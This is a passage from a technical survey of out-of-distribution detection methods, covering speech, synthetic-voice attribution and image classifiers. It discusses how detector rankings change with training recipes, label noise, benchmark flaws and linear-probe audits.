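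ODIN was a stronger competitor on the keyword MobileNet, averaging 94.62%. It did slightly better than nearest neighbours on the five OOD datasets that do not consist of keywords. Nearest neighbours had a higher average because they did much better on the two keyword datasets, with 84.14% compared with 77.58% on Speech Commands and 93.11% compared with 89.42% on Spanish keywords.

The result on Speech Commands is hard to interpret because the two sets of English keywords may overlap. Bukhsh and Saeed do not list their 31 keywords. Rusci and Tuytelaars, discussed next, removed ten Speech Commands words from the larger corpus before training on it. This suggests that the corpus contains those words, but they may not be among the 31. If a fifth of the test recordings were of known words and scored like ID recordings, a detector with an AUROC of 93% on the rest would have about 84% overall. The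 low figure could therefore mean either that new English words are hard to detect or that some of the words were not new.

### Keywords defined by a few recordings

Users often want to choose their own voice commands but will not record thousands of examples. In open-set keyword spotting with prototypes, a network trained on many other words turns each recording into a feature vector. The user records each chosen word a few times, and the average of the feature vectors becomes the word's prototype, without further training. A new recording gets the label of the closest prototype, or is rejected as unknown if that prototype is too far away. *Enhancing Few-shot Keyword Spotting Performance through Pre-Trained Self-supervised Speech Models* (2025) uses this rule with a threshold on cosine distance.

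Rusci and Tuytelaars (2023), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Learning for On-Device Customization of KeyWord Spotting Systems*, add a prototype for unknown words, which is the average of a few recordings of other words. If d_0 is the distance to this prototype and d_1 to d_N are the distances to the keywords, the probability of keyword k is

p_k = exp(−d_k) / (exp(−d_0) + exp(−d_1) + … + exp(−d_N)).

The system rejects a recording if the unknown prototype is the closest or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

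They trained networks on 500 words and tested them on ten others, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", with 20 further words as unknowns. One way of training was the triplet loss, which compares a recording with one of the same word and one of a different word:

loss = max(0, distance to same word − distance to different word + 0.5).

The loss is zero when the different word is at least 0.5 farther away than the same word. With ten recordings per keyword and a threshold that accepted 5% of unknown words, the network accepted and correctly labelled 76% of keyword recordings, rejected 21% and mislabelled about 3%. With five recordings per keyword, the share accepted and correctly labelled fell to 71%.

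A network of the same size trained with an ordinary classification loss reached only 52%. Its AUROC was 89%, compared with 94% for the triplet loss. Both networks learned from labelled words, so the difference comes from how training arranged the features. The triplet loss acts directly on distances, which the prototypes rely on.

Training a classifier on the ten target words, with an additional class for unknown words based on five other words, did not solve the problem. Without a rejection threshold, it labelled up to 95% of the target words correctly, but at 5% false acceptance the figure was again 76%. Five words were evidently too few for it to learn to recognize the other 20 as unknown.

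### Speakers

Speaker recognition works similarly. HyVox stores one prototype per enrolled speaker, computed from 60 seconds of speech, and labels a voice "unknown" if its similarity to every prototype is below a threshold. *VoxBlink2* (2024) provides a benchmark for this task, with small, medium and large sets of enrolled speakers and one, three or five recordings per speaker.

Enrolling more speakers makes it more likely that a stranger will be accepted, because the stranger needs to resemble only one of them. If a stranger had a 0.1% chance of passing as any given speaker, and these chances were independent, the chance of passing as at least one would be 1% with ten enrolled speakers and 63% with 1,000. Using a single threshold for all speakers also requires scores to be comparable across speakers. The system in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) uses such a threshold and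 calibrates its scores. There is little evidence about which post-hoc score best detects strangers, since most work in this area is on prototype similarity.

### Languages

Fernandes and Choudhary (2026), in *Anuvani-LID*, trained a classifier of 22 Indian languages and Indian English on 54,643 hours of speech. MSP detected music and non-Indian languages with an AUROC of 89% to 91%. The AUROC was 84% for Chhattisgarhi, a close relative of Hindi outside the label set. Near-OOD inputs are thus harder to detect in speech too, but which languages count as unknown is partly a matter of convention. The Indian census counts 56 mother tongues as Hindi, so an unfamiliar way of speaking may be a new language or a variety of a known one.

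Detection sometimes got worse as classification improved. In an experiment with less training data, Fernandes and Choudhary first sampled all languages equally and then in their natural proportions. This change raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.958 to 0.964 on familiar kinds of recordings, but lowered AUROC for unknown inputs from 84.0% to 79.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the full training run, detection peaked after 200,000 steps, while recognition of short and noisy recordings kept improving until training ended at 425,000 steps.

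A linear classifier using the network's top layer identified which collection a recording came from with 90% accuracy, compared with 25% for always guessing the largest collection. Removing this information changed the F1 score for language by only 0.1 points, so the network's language decisions hardly used it. A distance-based detector could still reject a known language because the recording came from an unfamiliar source.

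The TidyLang Challenge, described in *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (2026), is meant to prevent a similar confusion between language and voice. It uses multilingual speakers, so recognising the voice does not reveal the language. There are 35 languages for training and 40 new ones. For the new languages, a system judges whether two recordings are in the same language, which is a different task from rejecting unknown languages.

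### Sources of synthetic speech

The largest recent body of evidence concerns classifiers that identify which system generated a synthetic voice. New systems appear constantly, so these classifiers need to detect when a voice came from a system outside their classes.

Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, used Wav2Vec2-BERT, a network trained without labels on 4.5 million hours of speech. They kept it fixed and averaged its features over time. They compared three detectors, each tested on ten unseen systems:

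- the distance to the nearest training recordings, using the features as they are
- the entropy of a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained on the features
- the highest similarity to trained prototypes, one per class, after a trained linear layer

One setup of the experiment used a separate class for each known system, while the other grouped versions of the same system into one class. The FPR95 figures are calculated with OOD as the positive class.

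| Detector | AUROC: 120 classes | AUROC: 110 merged classes | FPR95: 120 classes | FPR95: 110 merged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82.1% | 78.5% | 54.6% | 66.9% |
| Logistic regression | 97.0% | 97.1% | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Trained prototypes | 98.5% | 99.4% | 11.3% | 2.0% |

Class labels made a large difference, even though they were used to train only a linear layer. The pretrained features contained the information needed to detect new systems, but the unweighted distance did not isolate it, probably because that distance also depends on words, voices and languages. The pattern was similar in text, where pretrained features alone were much worse for detecting new topics than new sources.

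Neamtu and colleagues conclude that merging versions of a system helps detection, but the table supports this only for the trained prototypes, not for the other two detectors. The nearest-neighbour score does not use the labels, so merging cannot have changed it directly. Its AUROC still fell by 3.6 points, so the recordings or the held-out systems must also have differed between the merged and unmerged setups. The benefit of merging therefore remains uncertain.

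In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) trained a network on 44 families of speech-generating systems and tested it on 11 new ones. Each class had several prototypes, each consisting of the features of a short stretch of a training recording. The detection score was a recording's similarity to the best-matching class minus its similarity to the second best. This margin worked much better than the highest similarity alone, because recordings from an unknown system tended to match several classes weakly.

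With three prototypes per class, average AUROC was 89.8%. Ten of the new families had AUROCs between 88% and 98%, but Veena's was only 56.3%. With a threshold chosen on validation data, the detector rejected only 2.4% of Veena's recordings. The network assigned 99.7% of them to the known system Orpheus, which is built on the same language model as Veena. The margin fails when an unknown system strongly resembles one known class and no other.

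Increasing the number of prototypes from three to six per class raised classification accuracy from 99.27% to 99.65% but lowered average AUROC to 83.8%. Negroni and colleagues suggest that with more prototypes, an unknown recording is more likely to be close to one of them. Morteza and Li saw a similar effect in a simulation when they increased the number of classes.

What counts as a new source is also debatable. A known architecture trained on new recordings could count as a new class or a variant of an old one. *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes* (2026) therefore tests new architectures and new training data separately.

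The choice of layer matters when a detector uses a self-supervised speech network, which is pretrained without labels. Neamtu and colleagues took features from the fourth of 24 layers because earlier work had found that early layers are better for detecting synthetic speech. In the vocoder experiments, the sixth layer of WavLM, another self-supervised network, gave the highest classification accuracy. In Fernandes and Choudhary's fine-tuned network, information about language was strongest in the 12th of 17 blocks. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) also uses WavLM features, but it is a one-class method that computes Mahalanobis distances using only genuine speech.

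### Emotions and spoken intents

There is much less evidence for emotion and spoken-intent classifiers, partly because "out-of-distribution" often refers to a different problem in that research. *SELM* (Bukhari, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can correctly label emotions in collections of recordings absent from its training data, rather than whether it can reject those recordings. *Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding* (2024) similarly studies how well models handle new intents and new combinations of familiar elements.

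Bukhsh and Saeed used emotional speech only as OOD data for other classifiers, so their results do not show whether an emotion classifier could detect an emotion that isn't one of its classes. This may be especially difficult if emotions form a spectrum, as Bukhari and colleagues describe them, because there would be no clear boundary between an unknown emotion and an unusual expression of a known one.

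## Why the ranking of detectors changes between studies

Two image studies can report very different results even when they use the same training data, architecture and detection formula. The ranking of detectors depends on how the classifier was trained, which images serve as OOD data and how much each detector is tuned.

### A common benchmark and one odd result

OpenOOD, a shared codebase with fixed ID and OOD datasets, was released in 2022 to make detectors comparable. For ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD sets are SSB-Hard, from Vaze and colleagues' work on open-set recognition, and NINCO. Its far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. Even in the first version, no detector was best overall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note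 that the best detectors for CIFAR-10 were not the best for CIFAR-100.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports results on OpenOOD's datasets, including results for its own method, PRISM. It uses ResNet-18 for the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Its ImageNet-1K average gives equal weight to near-OOD data, far-OOD data and an added "extreme" group that includes handwritten digits.

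| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Energy | 87.5% | 81.0% | 41.7% |
| GEN | 88.8% | 81.2% | 87.3% |
| SCALE | 81.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.7% | 63.8% | 89.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 91.1% | 80.5% | 89.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| PRISM | 94.5% | 86.6% | 90.0% |

The energy score's 41.7% on ImageNet-1K is surprisingly low, given that other comparisons under the OpenOOD protocol found about 84% with a ResNet-50. The extreme images cannot explain the whole difference. Even if the AUROC on them were zero, near- and far-OOD averages of 84% would give an overall average of 56%. A likely explanation is that the two ResNet-50s were trained with different recipes.

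### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much the training recipe matters by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks. All the networks were trained on ImageNet-1K, but some used heavier image augmentation, contrastive or self-supervised training, or newer recipes that aim for higher accuracy. Others used adversarial training, which teaches the network to classify images altered to fool it. The eight OOD test sets were the five from OpenOOD, two extreme sets (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing), and one of synthetic images that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor.

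Among networks with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level reached with the original recipe, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among more accurate networks it was −0.082, and across all 56 networks it was 0.04. Most of the less accurate networks were trained adversarially, so the positive correlation in that group may have more to do with adversarial training than with accuracy.

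The weak correlation at the upper end hides large differences between recipes. These AUROCs are averages over all detectors and OOD sets:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix (mixes altered versions of one image) | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 79.7% |
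| TorchVision 2 (combines MixUp, CutMix and other steps) | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The first three networks differ by less than 0.3 points in accuracy but by more than 10 points in AUROC. The most accurate network in the table has the lowest AUROC.

MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features. The feature vectors become shorter and vary less, and with TorchVision 2 the share of near-zero activations is more than 100 times as high as with the original recipe. The largest logits also fall into a narrower range, with more overlap between ID and OOD images. On iNaturalist, FPR95 rose as follows:

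| Score | Original recipe | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct caps high activations, which helps only if OOD images produce a particular pattern of activation. The newer training recipes change that pattern, and ReAct does worse than MaxLogit on models trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all had their best or nearly best results with the original recipe, which is the one researchers usually use when they develop and test detectors.

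Two less familiar detectors, GRAM and fDBD, were more stable. GRAM multiplies pairs of activations within each of several layers and checks whether the products fall in the range seen for ID images. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. Their AUROC was on average only 1.7 and 2.2 points lower, respectively, than with the original recipe, probably because neither depends much on the absolute size of the activations. Nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance were also fairly stable.

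SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, compared with 6.54 for GRAM. But its results varied more from network to network, so its average rank doesn't guarantee that it will work well on a network with an unusual training recipe.

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34%, the pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. When the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly, were excluded, the pairing accounted for about a third of the variation. A detector's result on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

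### Accuracy and misclassified images

These results seem to conflict with those of Vaze and colleagues, who found that more accurate classifiers detected unknown classes much better. Krumpl and colleagues point out that the earlier studies changed the architecture as well as the training and tested only a few detectors. A larger network may improve both accuracy and detection without one causing the other.

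Part of the correlation also follows from how AUROC works. If a is the classifier's accuracy on the ID images,

AUROC = a · AUROC(correctly classified ID against OOD) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified ID against OOD).

In a study of 56 networks, maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged an AUROC of 90.7% when separating correctly classified in-distribution images from OOD images, and 67.7% when separating misclassified ones from OOD images. If both figures stayed fixed, raising classification accuracy from 60% to 80% would raise MSP's overall AUROC from 81.5% to 86.1%, even though MSP would be no better at recognising OOD images. GRAM averaged 89.7% on both, so a change in accuracy alone would not affect its overall AUROC.

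*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) studied how wrong training labels affect OOD detection. It tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, using three small architectures and labels with either real annotation errors or artificial ones. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, median AUROC fell by more than 5%. MSP's median AUROC for separating misclassified images from OOD images was about 50%, which is chance level.

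Wrong labels change the ranking of detectors when each is scored by its best AUROC across the classifiers. Clothing1M contains pictures from shopping websites.

| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 83.0% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
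| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

Scores based on features lost less performance than MSP on Clothing1M, probably because they depend less on the predicted class. The figures are optimistic because they come from the best combination of architecture, training run and stopping point for each detector. That selection may also explain why Mahalanobis distance appears to improve when labels are wrong.

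Detection depends on the kind of label errors in the training data as well as their number. Errors spread at random over all images usually hurt detection more than the same number of real annotation errors, although classification accuracy was similar. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that random errors make the network less confident about everything, while real errors are concentrated in certain classes and images, so the network can remain confident about the rest.

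### Convolutional networks and transformers

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used four ID datasets of small images and grouped the OOD sets as near, middle or far by their similarity to the ID data in CLIP's features. They compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so flagging the classifier's mistakes did not improve a detector's measured performance.

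| Task | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, MaxLogit | No consistent leader |
| Middle | Energy, fDBD, similarity to class prototypes | Error of a nonlinear reconstruction of the features |
| Far-OOD | fDBD, similarity to class prototypes | ViM, length of the features outside the main subspace |

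The two networks differed in neural collapse. One measure of it is zero when the classifier's weights line up perfectly with the class means. This measure was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. Scores that compare an input with class means or decision boundaries may suit VGG-13 because its classes form tighter, more regular clusters. But the transformer was also pretrained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

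The usual division of OOD data into near and far hid some differences between detection scores. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores were statistically tied on far-OOD data with two groups. With three groups, one score performed best on the middle group and two others performed best on the far group.

A detector that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. GRAM worked well across the 56 training recipes, which all used the same architecture, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that it often did worse than guessing on a compact transformer and on MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions. Krumpl and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on a set of industrial images and found an AUROC of 95.3% with ResNet-18, 95.1% with ConvNeXt-S and 79.0% with a compact transformer.

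### Medical and industrial images

The PRISM study also compared detectors across domains. Its medical data cover tissue samples, video from inside the body and brain scans, and its industrial data include almonds, wheat and other foods on inspection lines. Average AUROC was as follows:

| Score | Natural images | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
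| SCALE | 77.7% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.2% | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| GRAM | 87.5% | 75.1% | 97.6% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

MSP was 5.7 points behind Mahalanobis++ on natural images and 26.3 points behind on medical ones. On the video data, MSP's AUROC was only 40.0%, so it tended to give OOD images higher confidence than ID images.

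The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, essentially the full method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, performed best on medical images but worst of these seven detectors on natural images. Early layers respond to texture and other simple patterns, which may reveal a different scanner or kind of tissue. The last layer mainly keeps information that helps separate the known classes.

PRISM uses all these layers without deciding in advance which matter most. It averages each layer's activations over the image, scales the result to length 1 and joins the vectors from all layers. It then finds the 512 directions in which the joined vectors vary most on ID data. The score is

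PRISM = −(smallest squared Mahalanobis distance within those directions) × (squared length of what lies outside them).

When the two factors were tested separately, the better one depended on the dataset. On medical images, the length outside the main directions had an AUROC of 95.7% and the distance within them 91.4%. On ImageNet-1K, the distance reached 89.9% and the length only 76.4%. Their product was within about a point of the better factor in both cases. PRISM was best on seven of the ten ID datasets, with the same settings throughout. One possible drawback of multiplying the factors is that an input with almost nothing outside the main directions gets a high score even if it is far from every class mean.

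### How tuning favours some detectors

Benchmarks often tune detectors' settings on a validation set that includes OOD images. This gives an advantage to detectors with more settings. In the study of 56 networks, Krumpl and colleagues tried 42 combinations for GEN, eight for ODIN and seven values for SCALE. MSP, MaxLogit, energy and Mahalanobis distance had nothing to tune. Retuning for every network was fairer than keeping defaults chosen for the original recipe, but only the detectors with settings to tune could benefit from the OOD examples.

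Whether the gain carries over depends on how closely the validation images resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. Krumpl and colleagues tested this with the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which learns a weight for each layer from OOD examples. They fitted the weights to one OOD dataset at a time and tested the detector on all the others. Most of the weight fell on early layers for some medical datasets, on middle layers for others, and on later layers for ImageNet-1K's OOD sets. The weights differed even between SSB-Hard and NINCO, which are both near-OOD sets for the same network. The detector's 98.4% on medical images is therefore a fair estimate only if the operator has representative OOD examples.

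Tuning can also favour one metric. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned their scores on ID data alone, using a metric that measures how often the system accepts an input it should have rejected, averaged over all thresholds. When they switched to FPR95, the original winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of the 48 OOD comparisons.

### Choosing a detector for a new setting

If no detector is best everywhere, an operator needs a way to choose one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict good detectors from measurements of neural collapse, which require only ID data. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network. The shortlist's average gap to the best detector was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single score.

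This comparison overstates the predictor's benefit, because a random shortlist of the same size also beat the strongest single score. Compared with random shortlists, the predictor reduced the shortfall by about 36% on near and middle OOD data and 65% on far data. The operator still has to choose among eight scores. On fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet networks, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

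Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, use labelled examples from the new setting instead. Their system has nine detectors and runs at most three per image, which language models select one by one. It first measures each detector's AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample and gives it the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1).

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at 50% or below gets a weight of zero. The experiments use CLIP-type encoders, which match images to class names, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary classifiers. With one encoder, energy had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on iNaturalist (98.5% against 93.1%) but a lower one on a set of tissue images (43.6% against 79.6%).

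On the tissue images, combining all nine detectors equally gave an AUROC of 68.6%, and weighting them gave 78.7%. SABRE reached 76.3% with an average of 2.6 detectors per image. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights reached 76.6%, so the benefit in this test came from the labelled sample, and the language models' selection added nothing.

The best single detector reached 79.9%. Wisell and Sekeh argue that an operator could not identify it in advance, but the labelled sample provides an estimate of every detector's AUROC. An operator could instead use the detector that does best on that sample, and would then need to run only one detector per image. Either approach depends on having OOD examples like those that will appear later.

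### Flaws in the test sets

Some images used as OOD examples contain objects from the known classes. A photograph labelled as a restaurant, for example, may show a dining table, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found that more than half of the images in some widely used test sets contained ImageNet-1K objects. They built the NINCO test set and checked every image in it to exclude such objects.

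Contamination of the OOD test set with ID images limits the AUROC of even a perfect detector. If a share q of the supposed OOD images are really ID and score like other ID images, its AUROC can be at most 1 − q/2, or 75% when q is one half. A detector that also rejects familiar objects in unusual scenes could score higher, so contamination can reverse a ranking. In the PRISM study, Krumpl and colleagues still found that overlap between ID and OOD images caused some errors on OpenOOD's data.

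Another flaw is that some test sets mix semantic and covariate shift. Images in Textures differ from ImageNet-1K photographs in both content and appearance, so a high AUROC does not show which difference the detector responded to. William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky reduced this problem in ImageNet-OOD, released in 2023, by taking new classes from the larger ImageNet collection. They found that detectors responded more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that newer detectors improved little on MSP under semantic shift alone.

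A test can also be too easy or practically impossible. Long and colleagues propose checking this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate ID from OOD images using the network's fixed features. In their audit of ImageNet-1K benchmarks, they train the probe on half the OOD images and an equal number of ID images. The check takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

A very high AUROC for the probe suggests that the test is so easy that mediocre detectors would score about as well as good ones. A very low AUROC suggests that the OOD images differ from the ID images only in ways the classifier has learned to ignore (outside its semantic difference space). Long and colleagues conclude from their audit that some benchmarks are unsuitable and that a few deserve more research. In their experiments with drawing styles, the choice of test mattered more than the choice of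 detector.

The linear probe learns from OOD examples, so a high AUROC does not mean that a detector without such examples could find the same difference. Detection may also be possible when the probe's AUROC is low. Suppose the ID data form two equal clusters centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the OOD data form one cluster of the same shape at (0, 0). The ID data are symmetrical around the OOD mean, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 50%. A detector based on relative Mahalanobis distance could still separate most OOD inputs from most ID inputs, because OOD inputs tend to lie between the class means.

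## Whether a classifier's representation can be enough

Nearly all the detectors described so far use a network trained to distinguish known classes. Li and colleagues argue that such a network is the wrong basis for OOD detection, whichever formula turns its activations into a score. Feature-based scores measure how unusual an input's features are, and output-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about the label. OOD detection instead requires the probability that the input came from another distribution.

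These quantities are often correlated, which is why the scores work as well as they do. Li and colleagues collect cases where they diverge. In one, described earlier, Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7% when used with a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They also trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

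### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

To find out how much of a detector's error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out images. The probe has OOD examples to learn from, so they treat its AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. They then split the error of Mahalanobis distance, which is 1 minus its AUROC, into three parts:

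- Indistinguishable features: 1 minus the AUROC of the probe.
- Irrelevant features: the gain in AUROC from using only the most useful directions in feature space.
- Other error: whatever remains.

Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 75%, or 86% when it uses the best directions, and the probe has an AUROC of 92%. Of the 25 points by which Mahalanobis distance falls short of 100%, 8 come from indistinguishable features (100 − 92), 11 from irrelevant features (86 − 75) and 6 from other causes (92 − 86).

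They chose the directions by running a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together and keeping the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. Across two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K, this raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the probe. ViM, which like relative Mahalanobis distance uses only ID data, brought little or no improvement on the same ViTs when ImageNet-OOD was the OOD dataset.

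Which directions help detection depends on the OOD data. With a ViT-S/16, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. An operator who does not know what OOD data will arrive therefore cannot select the useful directions in advance.

Combining scores did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP. The sum outperformed either score alone for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

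Detection improved slowly as the networks got larger. The largest of the 12 networks compared was a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2. Its probe still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse.

### Uncertain labels and unknown inputs

A photograph of a desk with a computer on it is in-distribution for ImageNet, but it has several correct labels, so a good classifier should be unsure which one to choose. Li and colleagues tested how well output-based scores separated such images, identified by human annotators, from ImageNet-OOD, and found an AUROC of only about 60%.

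The opposite error occurs when an unknown input fits one label well. Li and colleagues found that every output-based score they tested did about as well as guessing on the "striped" images in Textures. ImageNet-1K includes zebras, so stripes alone may activate enough features to make the network confident, though they did not test this explanation. Lang and colleagues describe a related "familiarity trap", in which new classes that closely resemble known ones tend to get confident labels.

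Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. It missed about two thirds of the OOD images, which makes it a poor safeguard on its own. MSP does not directly measure whether an input is OOD, but it can still be useful evidence. It flagged 33.5% of OOD images and 5% of ID images, so an OOD image was almost seven times as likely to be flagged. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a flag raises the probability that an input is OOD to about 6%.

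### How much the probe proves

If ID and OOD inputs have exactly the same distribution of features, no score computed from those features can separate them. But a linear probe's low AUROC does not show that the distributions are the same, because the probe can miss differences that a nonlinear detector would find, as in the earlier example of OOD inputs lying midway between two known clusters.

The probe also covers only one layer, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the most informative layer varies with the kind of OOD data. A convolutional network loses some information even within its last stage, when it averages each feature over many positions in the image. For example, activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both average 1, although the first indicates a strong local pattern and the second a weak one everywhere. *Catalyst* (2026) rescales existing scores using statistics of each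 feature from before this averaging, and reports consistent improvements across networks and datasets.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) identify another loss of information in the final layer. Small weights reduce the influence of some features on the logits. This helps to separate the known classes, but those features may be the ones that would reveal an unknown class. Their detector therefore uses the features before and after multiplication by the weights, and they found that both versions contributed to its performance.

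Balachandran (2026) independently found a similar gap between detectors with and without OOD examples while auditing a detector on a document benchmark. The paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes the two studies as complementary. In one test, Balachandran trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. A linear classifier trained on the network's features for examples from both datasets reached an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reached 63.5% on the same features. The features therefore contained most of the difference between the datasets, but the detectors could not find it without OOD examples.

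This gap varies widely. Balachandran also tested text, image and document classifiers. The supervised classifier led the best ordinary detector by 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, by roughly 2 to 10 points in most near-OOD tests, and by 28.7 points for a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware. In these tests, the supervised classifier used 77 numbers rather than the ordinary features. These numbers describe how the network responds when parts of it are disabled or disturbed.

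Such a supervised classifier does not set a general upper limit on detection performance. For example, when a film-review classifier was tested against news articles, the supervised classifier reached 91.8% using the network's responses to added noise, while Mahalanobis distance reached 94.0% using the ordinary features and no OOD examples.

A large gap can also come from a mistake in the test. In a benchmark of scanned documents, Balachandran labeled memos as OOD although the network had trained on them and the detector's reference data included them. The supervised classifier separated memos perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance reached only 55.5% because memos were in-distribution. After retraining without memos, the supervised classifier reached 98.5% and Mahalanobis distance 93.7%. An audit of 24 standard pairs of image datasets did not find this mistake.

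### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, a proposed explanation of why MaxLogit works, also predicts when it fails. If the score falls because familiar features are missing, then hiding part of a known object should make it look unknown. A picture containing both a known and an unknown object should look familiar, because the known object activates all the usual features.

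Dietterich and Guyer tested the idea with a classifier of eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains. They blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp to find which features depended on the object. For images of seven unknown classes, nearly all the variation in the largest logit came from features that respond to the presence of a known object and raise that object's logit. New patterns in the unknown objects contributed very little.

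Blurring also served as an extreme form of occlusion. MaxLogit separated known from unknown objects with an AUROC of 67.1% when the photographs were intact and 54.0% when the known objects were blurred.

The hypothesis suggests that training on more classes should improve detection without a change of score, because the network would learn more specific features and fewer of them would respond to an unknown object. Dietterich and Guyer took ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and another ten as unknown. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC of MaxLogit from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. Mahalanobis distance reached 58.8% on the same network, so better features did not help every detector equally.

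This evidence partly supports Li and colleagues. Measuring a lack of familiarity is not the same as measuring novelty, and it fails in predictable ways. But the experiment also shows that the classes an operator cares about do not determine a classifier's features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) instead adds a way to detect parts of an input that the existing features do not explain, and reports fewer missed anomalies as a result.

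### What in-distribution data alone can teach

Learning theory addresses a broader question, whether any method that sees only ID data can learn to detect OOD inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define the task as learnable if, as the training set grows, the method's error approaches the lowest error that any rule in a given family can achieve. This must happen for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. If α is the share of inputs that are OOD, the error of a rule is

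R_α = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out,

where R_in is its error on ID inputs and R_out its error on OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires a "linear condition" for every α:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out.

A different rule can achieve each minimum on the right, but on the left one rule has to do well on both kinds of input. The condition therefore holds only if a single rule can come as close as desired to both minima at once.

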